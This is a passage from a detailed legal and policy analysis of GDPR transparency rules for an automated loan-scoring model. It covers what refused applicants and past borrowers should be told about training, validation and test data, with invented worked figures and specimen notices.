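A pattern comes from many people's records, so the second item covers more than the applicant's own details. The Spanish outlet El Referente gives a very similar list of what people should learn about the logic, and adds accuracy or error values. Calculating an error value requires test data or something similar, so an applicant in Spain has better support for asking how reliable the model is than one who can cite only WP251.

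The AEPD describes its guide as "a mere introduction" that does not cover every possibility, according to a translation in *AEPA*, a note on the website AI-Regulation.com. But the guide still appears in the AEPD's *Tratamientos que incluyen Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025), a map of reference material.

A later technical note, the AEPD's *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*, requires controllers to document where a data set came from, how they transformed it, and why they selected or excluded data. It bases this duty on the principles of accuracy and accountability. An inspector can demand to see the records. The note gives the applicant no right to them, but a lender that has them cannot easily claim not to know what is in its training data.

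Other guidance is divided. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions*, from a research project that wrote data protection guidelines, recommends that people always know how and why an AI-assisted decision about them was made, or where their data was used to train and test a system. Past borrowers would therefore get the information about training and the applicant the information about the decision, which fits the narrow reading. The UK regulator's guidance recommends giving the person decided about a "data explanation" that also covers training and test data.

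These texts do not all have the same force:

| Text | What it contributes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Binding |
| GDPR Recital 71 | An explanation of the decision, and sound statistical procedures | Helps to interpret the articles, but creates no duty by itself |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Binds the Vienna court, and other national courts must follow the interpretation or ask the CJEU again |
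| WP251 | How the controller builds a profile, with statistics | Recommends, though the CJEU has cited other parts of it |
| AEPD guide (2020) | Data quality and patterns | Recommends, and shows how one authority reads the GDPR |
| PANELFIT guidelines | How and why for one group, training and testing for another | Advice from a research project |

A supervisory authority cannot fine a lender merely for ignoring WP251 or the Spanish guide. It would have to find a breach of the GDPR itself. The lender might still have trouble explaining why it left out information that its own regulator had recommended including years earlier.

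### Which past loans matter to the refused applicant?

The applicant can raise many objections to the refusal without knowing anything about the past loans, for instance that the missed payment is a mistake or that they have just won a large contract.

However, the lender's explanation by changed inputs cannot help an applicant who argues that the model is wrong about self-employed people, because it comes from rerunning the same model. If the model overstates the risk for every self-employed borrower, the results for "no missed payment" and "lower repayments" contain the same error.

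Suppose the 70,000 training loans date mostly from 2020 and 2021, when lockdowns closed many small businesses, and the 15,000 test loans are more recent. Of the test loans, 300 went to self-employed people. The model predicted that 30 of these borrowers would default, but only 18 did. Chance alone would typically move the number of defaults by about five in either direction, so a gap of twelve is suspicious but not conclusive. If the model overstates this applicant's risk to the same degree, a better estimate would be about 10% instead of 16.8%. That is below the lender's 12% limit, so the applicant should have got the loan.

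Nothing in the applicant's own file would reveal this. The AEPD gives the example of a table of eight people's salaries, seven of them men's. Every entry could be correct, and the table would still be unsuitable for estimates about women. People can use the right of access to check the entries about themselves, but that would not reveal a fault in the set as a whole.

The two readings treat the facts about the loans as follows:

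| Fact about the 100,000 loans | Use in contesting the refusal | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate comes from how past borrowers repaid | Shows that the lender is judging the applicant by others' behaviour | Probably owed, as a principle of the model | Owed |
| What the developers counted as a default | Shows what the 16.8% is a risk of: one late instalment, or never repaying | Probably owed | Owed |
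| The years the training loans cover | Useful if conditions for the self-employed have changed | Not owed | Owed where it bears on the result |
| Predicted and actual defaults among self-employed borrowers in the test data | May show that the model overstates the risk | Not owed | Owed |
| How the rejected versions did on the validation data | Very little, since only one version assessed the applicant | Not owed | Probably not owed |
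| The split into 70,000, 15,000 and 15,000 | None by itself | Not owed | Not owed |
| The individual loan files | Little, and they contain other people's data | Not owed | Generally not owed |

Even the wide reading does not entitle the applicant to the training data or a full description of them, because the Court's word "relevant" excludes most of what the developers know. Validation data have the weakest case for disclosure. They matter to the applicant mainly if the lender quotes an error rate from them, since that rate will tend to be too low.

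The narrow reading safely describes the minimum that must be disclosed. A lender that explains only how it used the applicant's own data can rely on the wording of the ruling, and an applicant who wants the figures for self-employed borrowers would be asking a court to go a step further than the CJEU has. But as a complete rule, the narrow reading fits badly with the Court's reasoning. People would have a right to contest automated decisions but lack the facts they need when the error is in what the model learned, which is a typical way for such a model to go wrong.

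The wide reading also has a practical weakness. The applicant cannot know that the gap between 30 and 18 exists, so the lender has to judge which facts would help the applicant challenge the refusal. A specific request makes that judgement harder to avoid. An applicant who asks "How many self-employed borrowers did you test the model on, and how often was it wrong about them?" is requesting two numbers that are plainly connected to the refusal, whereas a lender could easily give a general answer to "What data did you train the model on?" or refuse to answer it.

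## What would a useful account of the training, validation and test data contain?

An applicant may ask how many self-employed borrowers the lender tested its model on and how often the model was wrong about them. To interpret the two numbers, the applicant also needs to know which borrowers these were, when they borrowed and what the lender counted as a mistake. How much of this the GDPR requires is disputed, but a lender that wants to give a useful account can start from UK guidance, which is more detailed than WP251 or the Spanish guide.

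### The UK "data explanation"

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. One chapter, *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations of AI decisions into six types: the reasons for a decision, responsibility for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people.

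In the "data explanation", an organisation tells people which data about them it used in a particular decision and where it got them. It also tells them about the data behind the model:

- what training, validation and test data it collected, from which sources and by what methods
- who chose and recorded the data, and how it vetted data from third parties
- how it assessed quality, and what it did about problems, such as completing or removing records
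- how it split the data, and how it decided on the split
- how it prepared and labelled the data so as to make the model easier to explain
- what it did to make the data representative, relevant and accurately measured
- how it reduced possible bias

The ICO suggests that organisations could put some of this in the notice under Articles 13 and 14.

The list is a good inventory, but the purpose the ICO gives for it is too modest. The ICO says people need the input data to challenge a decision, while information about training and test data should "reassure" them that the organisation made responsible choices. A lender that writes to reassure may mention its quality checks and leave out that its model works badly for one group. The ICO covers error rates separately, under safety and performance, where it recognises that people may use them to contest a decision. A useful account combines the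 information about data with the error rates, and the best test of each item is whether it would let someone raise an objection they could not have raised before.

### What the guidance is worth in law

The guidance describes good practice and, as the ICO states in *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, is not a statutory code of practice. After the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO put a notice on the guidance's main page, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, saying that it was under review and might change. The ICO has not dropped the guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator listed it in October 2026 among the existing guidance it was building on.

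Since 12 May 2026, regulations have required the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the code should take effect in 2027 at the earliest. Courts would then have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the ICO would have to have regard to it in enforcement.

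The ICO (2026) also consulted until 29 May on new draft guidance about automated decisions. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft concentrates on the individual decision. Under its chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system found. Neither that chapter nor the one on people's rights mentions training or test data. The older guidance is therefore still the ICO's fullest statement on this subject, though it is under review and does not bind lenders in the EU.

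### Where the loans came from, and when

Suppose 20,000 of the lender's 70,000 training loans came from a rival it took over in 2022, which mostly financed cars through dealers. The lender checked payslips before granting its own loans, but the dealers typed in whatever income the customer stated.

Both kinds of loan now have an "income" column, but the figures mean different things. People tend to overstate their income when nobody checks it, so borrowers recorded at €3,000 in the dealers' loans probably earned less on average and defaulted more often than borrowers who really earned €3,000. A model trained on the mixture will overestimate the risk for an applicant who has proved an income of €3,000. Applicants can point this out if they know about the car loans, but not if they have been told only that the model was trained on "historical loan data".

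A lender can establish these facts only if somebody recorded them. Under the checklist in the ICO's *Task 2*, the part of the guidance on collecting data, organisations should know where their data came from, how they were collected and for what original purpose. *Task 2* also describes PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording which data, people and organisations contributed to a result. With such records, the lender could trace one applicant's estimate back to the credit agency's report, and the model back to the two sets of loans. An online demonstration applies PROV to a loan decision. The ICO acknowledges that PROV does not explain how the model turns inputs into an estimate, so the lender would need another method for that.

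The account should say when the lender granted the loans and when it stopped following them. It could say that the training loans date from July 2019 to June 2022, that 50,000 of them are from 2020 and 2021, and that the lender followed each loan for 24 months. "Loans from 2019 to 2022" would be accurate but would hide how much the model depends on the pandemic years. The applicant could object that their trade has recovered since. The lender might answer that state support and payment holidays kept defaults down in those years, so the model could just as well be too generous. The dates do not prove an error, but they give the applicant a reason to ask how the model did on newer loans.

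### Who is missing

Some people are underrepresented in the data because the lender had few customers like them. If 2% of the training loans went to self-employed people, the model learned about them from 1,400 loans. If 6% of those defaulted, it had only 84 cases to learn what makes a self-employed borrower a bad risk. If the lender has since started advertising to small businesses, self-employed people might now make up 10% of its applicants but only 2% of the training data.

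To find such a gap, the lender compares the make-up of the training data with that of its current applicants. It also has to ask someone who knows the field which differences matter, as the ICO recommends. One remedy is to re-weight the data. If each of the 1,400 loans counts about 5.4 times in training, self-employed people make up 10% of the total weight. But the lender still has only 84 defaults, and re-weighting also amplifies any chance patterns in them. Collecting more data works better. Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection* quotes the regulator's example of adding data points on loan applications from women.

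More loans of the same kind will not fill the other gap, because the lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 500 self-employed people applied in the months the test data cover, and the lender's staff granted loans to 300 of them. Nobody knows whether the other 200 would have repaid.

This makes the test result much less certain than it looks. If the model is wrong about 48 of the 300, its error rate across all 500 applicants could be anywhere from 9.6% (48 errors, if it is right about all of the other 200) to 49.6% (248 errors, if it is wrong about all of them). Both extremes are unlikely, but the test data cannot show where the true rate lies between them.

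The direction of the resulting error is also hard to predict. If the staff granted loans only to self-employed people with excellent accounts, and the model does not use the accounts, then it has learned from unusually safe borrowers and will underestimate the risk for other self-employed applicants. If the staff turned down everyone who had been in business for less than two years, the training data contain no such borrowers and the model can only extrapolate. An applicant with fourteen months in business could then fairly say that the estimate is not based on data about people like them.

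Lenders can reduce this gap in several ways. They can grant a small random sample of loans that they would normally refuse, and accept the losses. They can ask a credit agency whether the people they refused later repaid other lenders. They can also estimate the missing outcomes statistically, but this requires assumptions about the refused applicants that they cannot check. The account should say which method the lender used, or that it used none.

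### What counted as "default"

The label is the outcome attached to each example, which the model learns to predict. For the lender, it is whether the borrower defaulted, and someone had to define default. EU bank capital rules treat a borrower as in default when a material amount is more than 90 days overdue. A lender could also count anyone who was ever 30 days late.

This choice can change how risky a group looks. The invented figures below are for the 15,000 test loans:

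| Definition of default | Self-employed (300 loans) | Everyone else (14,700 loans) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90 days overdue | 18 (6%) | 732 (5%) |
| Ever 30 days overdue | 45 (15%) | 1,176 (8%) |

Self-employed people often pay late because their own customers pay late. Under the 90-day rule, they are slightly riskier than others. Under the 30-day rule, they look almost twice as risky, although most of the late payers caught up and the lender lost little on them. If the lender used the 30-day rule, the applicant could object that the "risk that you will stop repaying" in the refusal letter is the risk of one late instalment.

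The definition also needs a time limit. A borrower who took out a loan three months ago has had little time to default, and counting that loan as "repaid" would make recent borrowers look safer than they are. The lender avoids this by following every loan for the same period.

Loan labels come from payment records, but an employer that trains a model to find "good" applicants may have only managers' ratings of past staff. The model will then learn the managers' preferences along with any information the ratings contain about performance. The ICO advises asking people who label data to record their reasons as well, such as why an X-ray shows a tumour. It would help a rejected job applicant to know that "good" was based on one manager's rating after six months.

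The ICO treats these early choices, such as which parts of the real-world problem an organisation includes in its decision-making, as possible sources of unfairness. They are easy to overlook because a wrong definition produces no visible errors, and the model may predict the wrong thing very accurately.

### Checks and corrections

Almost every large data set has gaps. Suppose 5,000 of the training loans have no income on file, including 350 of the 1,400 loans to self-employed people, who had no payslips to show, and the developers filled each gap with the median income of all borrowers, €2,900.

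One of these self-employed borrowers actually earned €1,800 and spent €540, or 30%, on loan repayments. The corrected record puts the share at 19%. If that borrower defaulted, the model learns from an example of a self-employed person defaulting with modest debts. Enough such examples will raise the 0.3 that the model adds for being self-employed, and a new self-employed applicant with accurate records will then be rated a higher risk because other people's records were missing.

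Leaving out the incomplete loans would have been no better, because it would have removed a quarter of the self-employed borrowers and only 7% of the others. The developers could have looked up the tax returns or, failing that, marked the income as unknown, so that the model did not learn from invented figures.

A statement that the lender "cleaned" its data could refer to any of these options. The applicant needs to know what was wrong, how many records it affected, which groups they belonged to and what the developers did. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on data protection and AI, recommends recording each problem found, how the organisation measured it, what it did about it and what risk remains. This advice was meant for regulators, but the same four points would also be useful to the applicant. The chapter also warns that documents must match the version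 of the system in use. If the lender retrains its model every spring but leaves last year's description on its website, an applicant who contests a decision will be relying on a description of a model that did not assess them.

### How the developers divided the loans

Which loans went into which set matters much more to the applicant than the proportions, because a bad division can make a poor model look good.

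The most common fault is leakage, where information from the training data gets into the test. The lender's data are a list of loans, and some people have borrowed twice. If one of a person's loans is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model may have partly memorised that person. The simple formula with three inputs could not do this, but a model with hundreds of inputs can, because the combination of postcode, date of birth, employer and income may fit only one borrower. If that borrower repaid in 2020, the model will predict that they repay in 2023. That prediction will usually be right, even if the model has learned nothing about other people.

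Suppose that 3,000 of the 15,000 test loans went to borrowers who were also in the training data, and that the model errs on 90 of those loans, or 3%. On the other 12,000 it errs on 1,110, or 9.25%. The lender adds these up and reports 1,200 errors in 15,000, or 8%. But a first-time applicant is not in the training data, so the rate that applies to them is 9.25%. The 8% would be a fair forecast only if one in five future applicants were also in the training data.

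The remedy is to split the data by borrower instead of by loan, so that all of a borrower's loans go into the same set. It also makes sense to test on newer loans than those used for training, because the model's real task is to predict future outcomes. Returning customers can still appear in both sets, so the lender has to check for them separately.

Leakage can also come from a single column in the data. If the loan file includes the number of reminder letters sent, the model will predict default very well in the test, because the lender sends reminders to people who have stopped paying. But that number is always zero for new applicants, so it can't help the model assess them.

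An applicant can hardly discover any of this alone, but can ask whether anyone appears in both sets and whether every input was available on the day of the application. For the validation data, the lender need only say how many versions it compared, and whether it tested the chosen version alone and just once.

### Test results, overall and by group

The test works by comparing what the model would have decided with what happened. The lender's model makes an error if it would have refused a borrower who repaid, or accepted one who defaulted. The following results are again invented, with the 90-day definition of default:

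| | All test loans | Loans to self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 15,000 | 300 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 750 | 18 |
| Model would have refused, but borrower repaid | 900 | 40 |
| Model would have accepted, but borrower defaulted | 300 | 8 |
| Total errors | 1,200 (8%) | 48 (16%) |

The error rate in a test is an estimate, because another 15,000 loans would have given a slightly different number. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For an error rate p in a test of n loans, an approximate interval is

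p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For all loans, the square root is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 15,000) = 0.0022. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 7.6% to 8.4%. For self-employed people, the square root is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 300) = 0.0212, which gives 4.1 points and an interval from about 11.9% to 20.1%. If the lender repeated the test many times with fresh loans of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true error rate.

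The interval for the self-employed is almost ten times as wide, mainly because there are so few of them. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the model's true error rate for self-employed people were 8%, 300 loans would produce about 24 errors, give or take five, and the lender found 48. With only 30 self-employed people in the test and five errors, the interval would have run from about 3% to 30%, and the lender could not have told whether the model was less accurate for them.

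A lender that tests many groups will sometimes find a difference that is due only to chance. Among 20 groups with no real difference, on average one will fall outside its 95% range. This is a reason to report how many groups the lender examined, but testing many groups does not explain a result as extreme as 48 errors against 24.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from random sampling. It does not account for the 200 applicants whose outcomes are unknown, and data leakage or a poor definition of default would not widen it.

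The overall error rate is also easy to misread. Accepting everyone in the test would have produced only 750 errors, or 5%, which looks better than the model's 8%. The lender uses the model anyway because the two kinds of error have different costs. By setting a limit of 12%, it treats one default as costing about seven times what it earns on a repaid loan. Measured in earnings from one repaid loan, accepting everyone costs 750 × 7 = 5,250, and using the model costs 300 × 7 + 900 = 3,000.

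The applicant cares more about the 900 wrong refusals than about the lender's total. The model would have refused 6% of the 14,250 borrowers who repaid, but 40 of the 282 who were self-employed, or 14%. Self-employed borrowers who repaid would therefore have been more than twice as likely to be refused as repaying borrowers overall. The ICO recommends publishing these more detailed measures alongside overall accuracy, with an explanation that non-specialists can follow and a clear indication of the uncertainty.

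This does not show that the lender was wrong to refuse this applicant. Of the 50 self-employed people the model would have refused, 10 (20%) defaulted. That is above the 12% limit, so the lender can defend these refusals as a group. But the model predicted 30 defaults among self-employed borrowers when there were 18, and that overestimate could have decided this case. The applicant can reasonably ask the staff member reviewing the decision to give the estimate less weight and the business accounts more.

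### Datasheets and model cards

A lender will struggle to collect all this after a complaint, since the developers may have left and nobody may remember why 350 incomes are the same. Researchers have proposed two standard documents for recording this information during development.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The creators of a data set answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should and should not use it for, and who maintains it. For the lender's data, the answers would include the dealers' car loans, the pandemic years, the filled-in incomes and the 90-day rule.

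Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents about a finished model. A model card describes the model's intended use, training and test data, performance measures and known limitations. The most useful part for the applicant is the breakdown of results by group and by combinations of groups, such as self-employed women. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers may be unable to describe their training data fully, and asked in that case for at least each relevant group's share of the data.

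A datasheet has no error rates, because it describes data that people may use for many models. A model card has them but may include little about how the labels were produced. Both documents are meant mainly for developers and other professional users, not for a refused borrower, so the lender still has to pick out what matters and explain it in plain language. The people who create the dataset or model also fill in these documents themselves, usually without an outside check, and a developer who did not notice the leakage will not report it.

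### When the model itself defies explanation

An account of the data is most useful when it is hard to explain how the model reached its result. In *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2022) asked whether a controller could explain decisions well enough to satisfy the GDPR in two scenarios, credit scoring and the diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical images.

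They answered that current techniques, especially deep learning (training networks with many layers), cannot establish clear causal links between the input data and the decision. In their view, even simple credit models have similar limits, and a generally understandable explanation may be impossible for the medical images. A strict reading of the GDPR would then leave two bad options, prohibiting the most advanced systems or tolerating systems that break the transparency rules.

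Hamon and colleagues propose a middle way between the two. Where the best available explanation is not good enough, the controller should add other safeguards. It could disclose meaningful information from its data protection impact assessment, the analysis of risks and countermeasures that Article 35 requires for high-risk processing. Both scenarios would need an assessment, especially the medical one because it involves health data and vulnerable patients. The controller could also justify the system under the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness, accuracy and data minimisation.

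They do not propose a data account, but one would fit their argument well. A patient gains little from learning that slightly different pixels would have changed the diagnosis. "The computer learned from 4,000 scans from two hospitals" is easier to understand and more useful. If most scans of infected patients came from one hospital and most scans of healthy people from the other, the model may have learned to recognise the hospital's scanner. The patient's doctor could ask about this possibility, and about how the developers knew who was infected, without understanding the network.

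The argument has a limit that became clearer after 2022. The CJEU now requires controllers to explain how they used the person's own data, so a hospital could not substitute a description of the training scans.

### A specimen in two layers

Few loan applicants will read several pages about test data, but some readers will want them. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) point to advocates who support people affected by automated decisions and want to understand a model and its limitations as a whole. In an example from the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decisions, a retailer that offers credit gives customers a short summary and links to more detail for those who need it.

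The lender can do the same. It should put the facts most likely to support an objection in the short text, because few of the people a weakness affects will see it if it appears only on the second page. The fuller page should leave out results for very small groups, which are too uncertain to be useful and may disclose how particular people repaid their loans. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) asks organisations to assess the risk of such disclosure before they decide how much detail to give.

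The short text could follow the lender's description of the input data:

> The computer learned to estimate risk from 70,000 loans granted between July 2019 and June 2022, most of them during the pandemic. We then tested it on 15,000 newer loans. It was wrong about 8 in every 100 of them. In most of these mistakes, it would have refused someone who repaid. It is less reliable for self-employed people. It would have refused 14 in every 100 self-employed borrowers who repaid, compared with 6 in every 100 of all borrowers who repaid. If you are self-employed and we refuse you, you can send us your accounts and ask a member of staff to decide again. There is more about the loans and the test on the next page.

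The next page could look like this:

| Your question | Our answer |
|---|---|
| Whose loans did the computer learn from? | 50,000 of our own loans and 20,000 from a lender we took over in 2022, mostly for cars. We checked incomes for our own loans. The other lender did not, so some of its figures are probably too high. |
| Who is missing? | Only 1,400 of the 70,000 loans went to self-employed people. We do not know whether people we refused would have repaid. We refused almost everyone who had been in business for less than two years, so the estimate is least reliable for them. |
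| What do you count as "stopped repaying"? | A payment more than 90 days overdue within two years of the start of the loan. Shorter delays do not count. |
| Did you change any of the data? | Income was missing for 5,000 loans, including 350 to self-employed people. We filled in €2,900, the middle income of all borrowers. This may make the estimate too high for self-employed people, and we are replacing these figures with incomes from tax returns. |
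| How did you choose and test the model? | We compared 20 versions on 15,000 other loans, from July to December 2022. We tested only the best one, once, on 15,000 loans from January to June 2023. Nobody's loans are in more than one of the three sets. |
| How often was it wrong? | It was wrong about 1,200 of the 15,000 loans (8%; allowing for chance, 7.6% to 8.4%). It would have refused 900 people who repaid and accepted 300 who did not. |
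| And for self-employed people? | It was wrong about 48 of 300 loans (16%; allowing for chance, 11.9% to 20.1%). It would have refused 40 people who repaid and accepted 8 who did not. It predicted 30 defaults, and there were 18. |
| Which other groups did you check? | We checked 12 groups by age, sex, region and type of work. Only the result for self-employed people differed by more than chance would explain. We do not publish results for groups with fewer than 100 loans. |
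| Is this page up to date? | It describes the version we have used since January 2026. If we assessed you with an earlier version, ask us for the page that applied then. |

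## What are people whose data trained the model owed, and when may they be left uninformed?

The lender's specimen notice tells a new applicant that the computer learned from past loans. The lender also owes a notice to the people who took out those loans. It does not have to explain the "logic involved" to them, but it is using their files, perhaps years after they repaid, and they can object only if they know about it.

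### What a past borrower needs to know

The lender must give borrowers the ordinary information listed in Articles 13 and 14 whether their loans are in the training, validation or test set, because testing a model on someone's file uses their data just as training does. It must mention the model when it states the purpose of the processing. It must also give the legal basis, usually the borrower's consent or the lender's own "legitimate interests". Article 6(1)(f) allows processing necessary for such interests unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. A lender that relies on it must say what its interest is.

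The lender may delete the loan file a fixed number of years after the last repayment while its developers keep a copy for retraining. In that case, a notice that gives only the loan file's storage period is misleading. For the credit agency's data, the lender must also name the categories of data and the source, as it does for applicants.

If the lender relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 lets borrowers object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation. The lender must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. It must tell borrowers about this right explicitly and separately from other information.

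An objection works best before training. Afterwards the lender can delete the record, but the model still reflects it until it is retrained. For this reason the French data protection authority's *Informing data subjects* (CNIL, 2026) recommends leaving a reasonable time between notice and training when the data are particularly sensitive. The delay matters little for the lender's simple formula, since one loan in 70,000 barely changes it. It matters much more for a large language model, which may store a passage about someone and later repeat it.

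### When old data get a new purpose

Whether the lender has to write to someone who borrowed in 2019 depends on what it told them then.

| What the 2019 notice gave as the purpose | Does the borrower need a new notice before training? |
|---|---|
| "To assess your application and manage your loan" | Yes. Building a model for other people's applications is a new purpose. |
| "To assess your application, manage your loan, and build and test the models we use to assess applications" | No, if the rest of the notice is still correct. |
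| "To provide and improve our services" | Almost certainly. Few borrowers would take this to mean training a model. |

Informing people of a new use does not make it lawful. Under Article 6(4), a new purpose must be compatible with the old one unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use. Relevant factors include the link between the purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, and the possible consequences. If the data came from loan applications, a model for assessing loans is close to the original purpose, but a model for predicting who will respond to gambling advertisements is not.

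Article 13(3) requires information about the new purpose and any relevant items from Article 13(2), such as the storage period and the person's rights, but it omits the legal basis, which is in Article 13(1). A borrower who does not know that the lender relies on legitimate interests cannot tell whether they have a right to object. The CNIL lists the legal basis and the interest among the information that anyone who builds or uses a training data set should provide, and a lender should provide both.

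If the lender plans to train a new version of its model in March 2027, it could send this e-mail in January:

> You took out a loan with us in 2019. In March we plan to use your loan file, with those of other past customers, to build and test a new version of the computer model that decides on loan applications. We will use your income, type of work and debts at the time, your repayments, and the missed payments that Example Credit Agency reported to us. Your old loan will not change.
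>
> **You can object.** If you reply "no" by 15 February, we will leave your file out. You do not have to give a reason. You can also object later, but the model will keep what it has learned from your file until we next train it.
>
> We rely on our legitimate interest in lending to people who can repay (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR). Example Analytics will build the model for us and may not use your file for anything else. We will delete the training copy by the end of 2029. You can ask to see or correct your data, and you can complain to the data protection authority. Our address, our data protection officer's contact details and a full list of your rights are on our privacy page.

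Accepting objections without a reason goes further than Article 21. It also saves the lender from having to judge each borrower's circumstances.

### Anonymous and synthetic loans

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Deleting names is not enough, because the other details in a loan file may still fit only one borrower. A table showing that 18 of 300 self-employed borrowers defaulted does not single out any borrower.

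Even if the training data are truly anonymous, the lender made them from borrowers' real files, so it should tell borrowers that it anonymises their data to build models. After that, it owes them no information about the anonymous set, which it could not use to contact them.

A lender that sends coded files to an outside developer must still tell borrowers about the developer, even if the developer has no key and could never work out who they are. In a 2025 case on the parallel rules for EU institutions, the CJEU held that the duty to name recipients depends on whether the original controller could identify the people when it collected the data.

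The lender's finished model is a formula of four numbers, from which nothing can be learned about any borrower, but some other models memorise parts of their training data. Where the GDPR applies to such a model, the CNIL says people should be informed about the memorised data. It also recommends that the provider explain the risk of someone extracting the data and how to report it if that happens.

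Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Suppose the lender trains such a program on its 70,000 loans and uses it to produce 70,000 invented ones. The program learned from real borrowers' data, so the lender owes them the same notice as before. The invented loans need no notice if nobody can trace them to a real person, but the lender has to check this. A program that overfits may reproduce an unusual record almost exactly, such as a large loan to the only vet in a small town.

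Synthetic data also do not correct errors in the original data. If the dealers overstated incomes in 20,000 car loans, synthetic loans generated from them will contain the same pattern. A refused applicant would still need to know about the real loans.

### The exemptions

Whether a controller may leave people uninformed depends heavily on where it got the data.

| Ground for not informing | Data from the person (Article 13) | Data from elsewhere (Article 14) |
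|---|---|---|
| The person already has the information | Yes, 13(4) | Yes, 14(5)(a) |
| Informing them is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the aims of the processing | No | Yes, 14(5)(b), with protective measures that include a public notice |
| EU or national law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data, and protects the person's interests | No | Yes, 14(5)(c) |
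| A legal duty of professional secrecy requires confidentiality | No | Yes, 14(5)(d) |

Under Article 23, EU or national law can further restrict the duties to inform people. Professional secrecy covers confidentiality duties such as a doctor's, and is distinct from a company's wish to protect its trade secrets.

The exemption for people who already have the information covers only the information they have. Suppose the rival that the lender took over had told its car-loan customers that it might use their data to build models. They would still not know that another company was now doing so, or how to object. The CNIL points out that a controller that gets data from a third party has to make sure people have full information about the controller's own processing. The third party can pass this information on. In the CNIL's example, an online education service tells its customers that a named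 company will use their data to develop an AI system for teachers, and refers them to that company's notice.

In *Másdi*, the Hungarian case about COVID-19 certificates, the CJEU held that the exemption for collection laid down by law also covers data that the controller generates. A government office had obtained some of the data from other bodies and generated the rest, such as the certificate's serial number. The court also held that a supervisory authority handling a complaint may check whether the national law contains suitable measures to protect people's interests, but may not use that check to examine the security of the processing under Article 32.

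This exemption could cover a report that the law requires the lender to obtain before granting a loan. It would probably not cover training a model on the same report five years later, because that law did not provide for training. A tax office that trains a fraud model on wage data that employers must send has a better argument, but only if the law makes that use foreseeable.

### Would it take too much effort to tell past customers?

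To rely on the disproportionate effort exemption, a controller has to weigh the burden of informing people against the effect on them, and document the result. Under Recital 62, it should consider the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. The CNIL adds the cost of contacting people, whether contact details are missing or old (for example, more than ten years old), and how sensitive and identifying the data are. In 2021 Iakovina Kindylidi and Inês Antas de Barros proposed a risk assessment for applying the exemption to AI training data. A risk-based approach suits the exemption because the same effort may be excessive for harmless data and reasonable for data about people's debts.

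Suppose the 100,000 loans went to 90,000 people. The lender has a working e-mail address for 70,000 of them and only a postal address for 15,000. It has no current contact details for the remaining 5,000.

The lender can easily inform the 70,000 people whose e-mail addresses it still has. The CNIL says that a controller reusing its customers' data should always inform them individually if it has their e-mail address. Letters to the 15,000 would cost about €22,500 at €1.50 each. That is a small amount for a lender that will use the model to decide thousands of loans, and the data concern people's debts.

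The lender might argue that tracing the other 5,000 would take too much effort. It can make that argument for the credit agency's data, but not for the income and work details on the application form, because Article 13 has no such exemption. In its example, the CNIL treats reuse of customer data as a question of disproportionate effort. This suggests that it might accept a public notice for customers who cannot be reached, although the wording of Article 13 does not support this.

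The cautious solution is to leave the 5,000 out, but a model trained without them could underestimate the risk, because people who have moved without leaving an address may have defaulted more often than others. The lender could instead pay to trace them, or reduce their files to anonymous totals and use those to correct the model.

If the lender received the car-loan files from its rival as a separate company, Article 14 covers all the data in them, and the exemption is available in principle. It would not help much, because the lender collected repayments on these loans until recently and so must have had some way to contact the borrowers.

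### Would it take too much effort to tell people on scraped web pages?

Web scraping means using software to copy large numbers of web pages. The CNIL judges it case by case and does not regard it as unlawful in itself. Article 14 applies because the data do not come from the people themselves.

The European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted that informing each person is usually not practicable when a company scrapes large amounts of data. The exemption could therefore apply if the company meets all of its conditions. Article 13 applies to what users type into ChatGPT, because that data comes directly from them. The taskforce thought it particularly important to tell users that OpenAI may use their input for training.

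However, the amount of data does not by itself decide whether people must be told. Suppose the lender scrapes 40,000 customer reviews of small businesses to see whether bad reviews predict default. The pages show the owners' names and e-mail addresses, and the lender matches them to its loan files. The lender has no good reason not to tell the owners, because it can easily write to them and secretly linking the reviews to their debts could affect them considerably.

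The reviewers are a different case because they used pseudonyms, which the lender did not keep. To inform the reviewers, it would have to identify them, and so collect more data about them than it needs. The CNIL considers a general notice sufficient in most cases of this kind. It takes the same view of most large language models trained on many websites, if the data pose no risk and the people concerned are bound to know that the data are public, as with an open encyclopaedia. It wants a case-by-case assessment for data that directly identify people.

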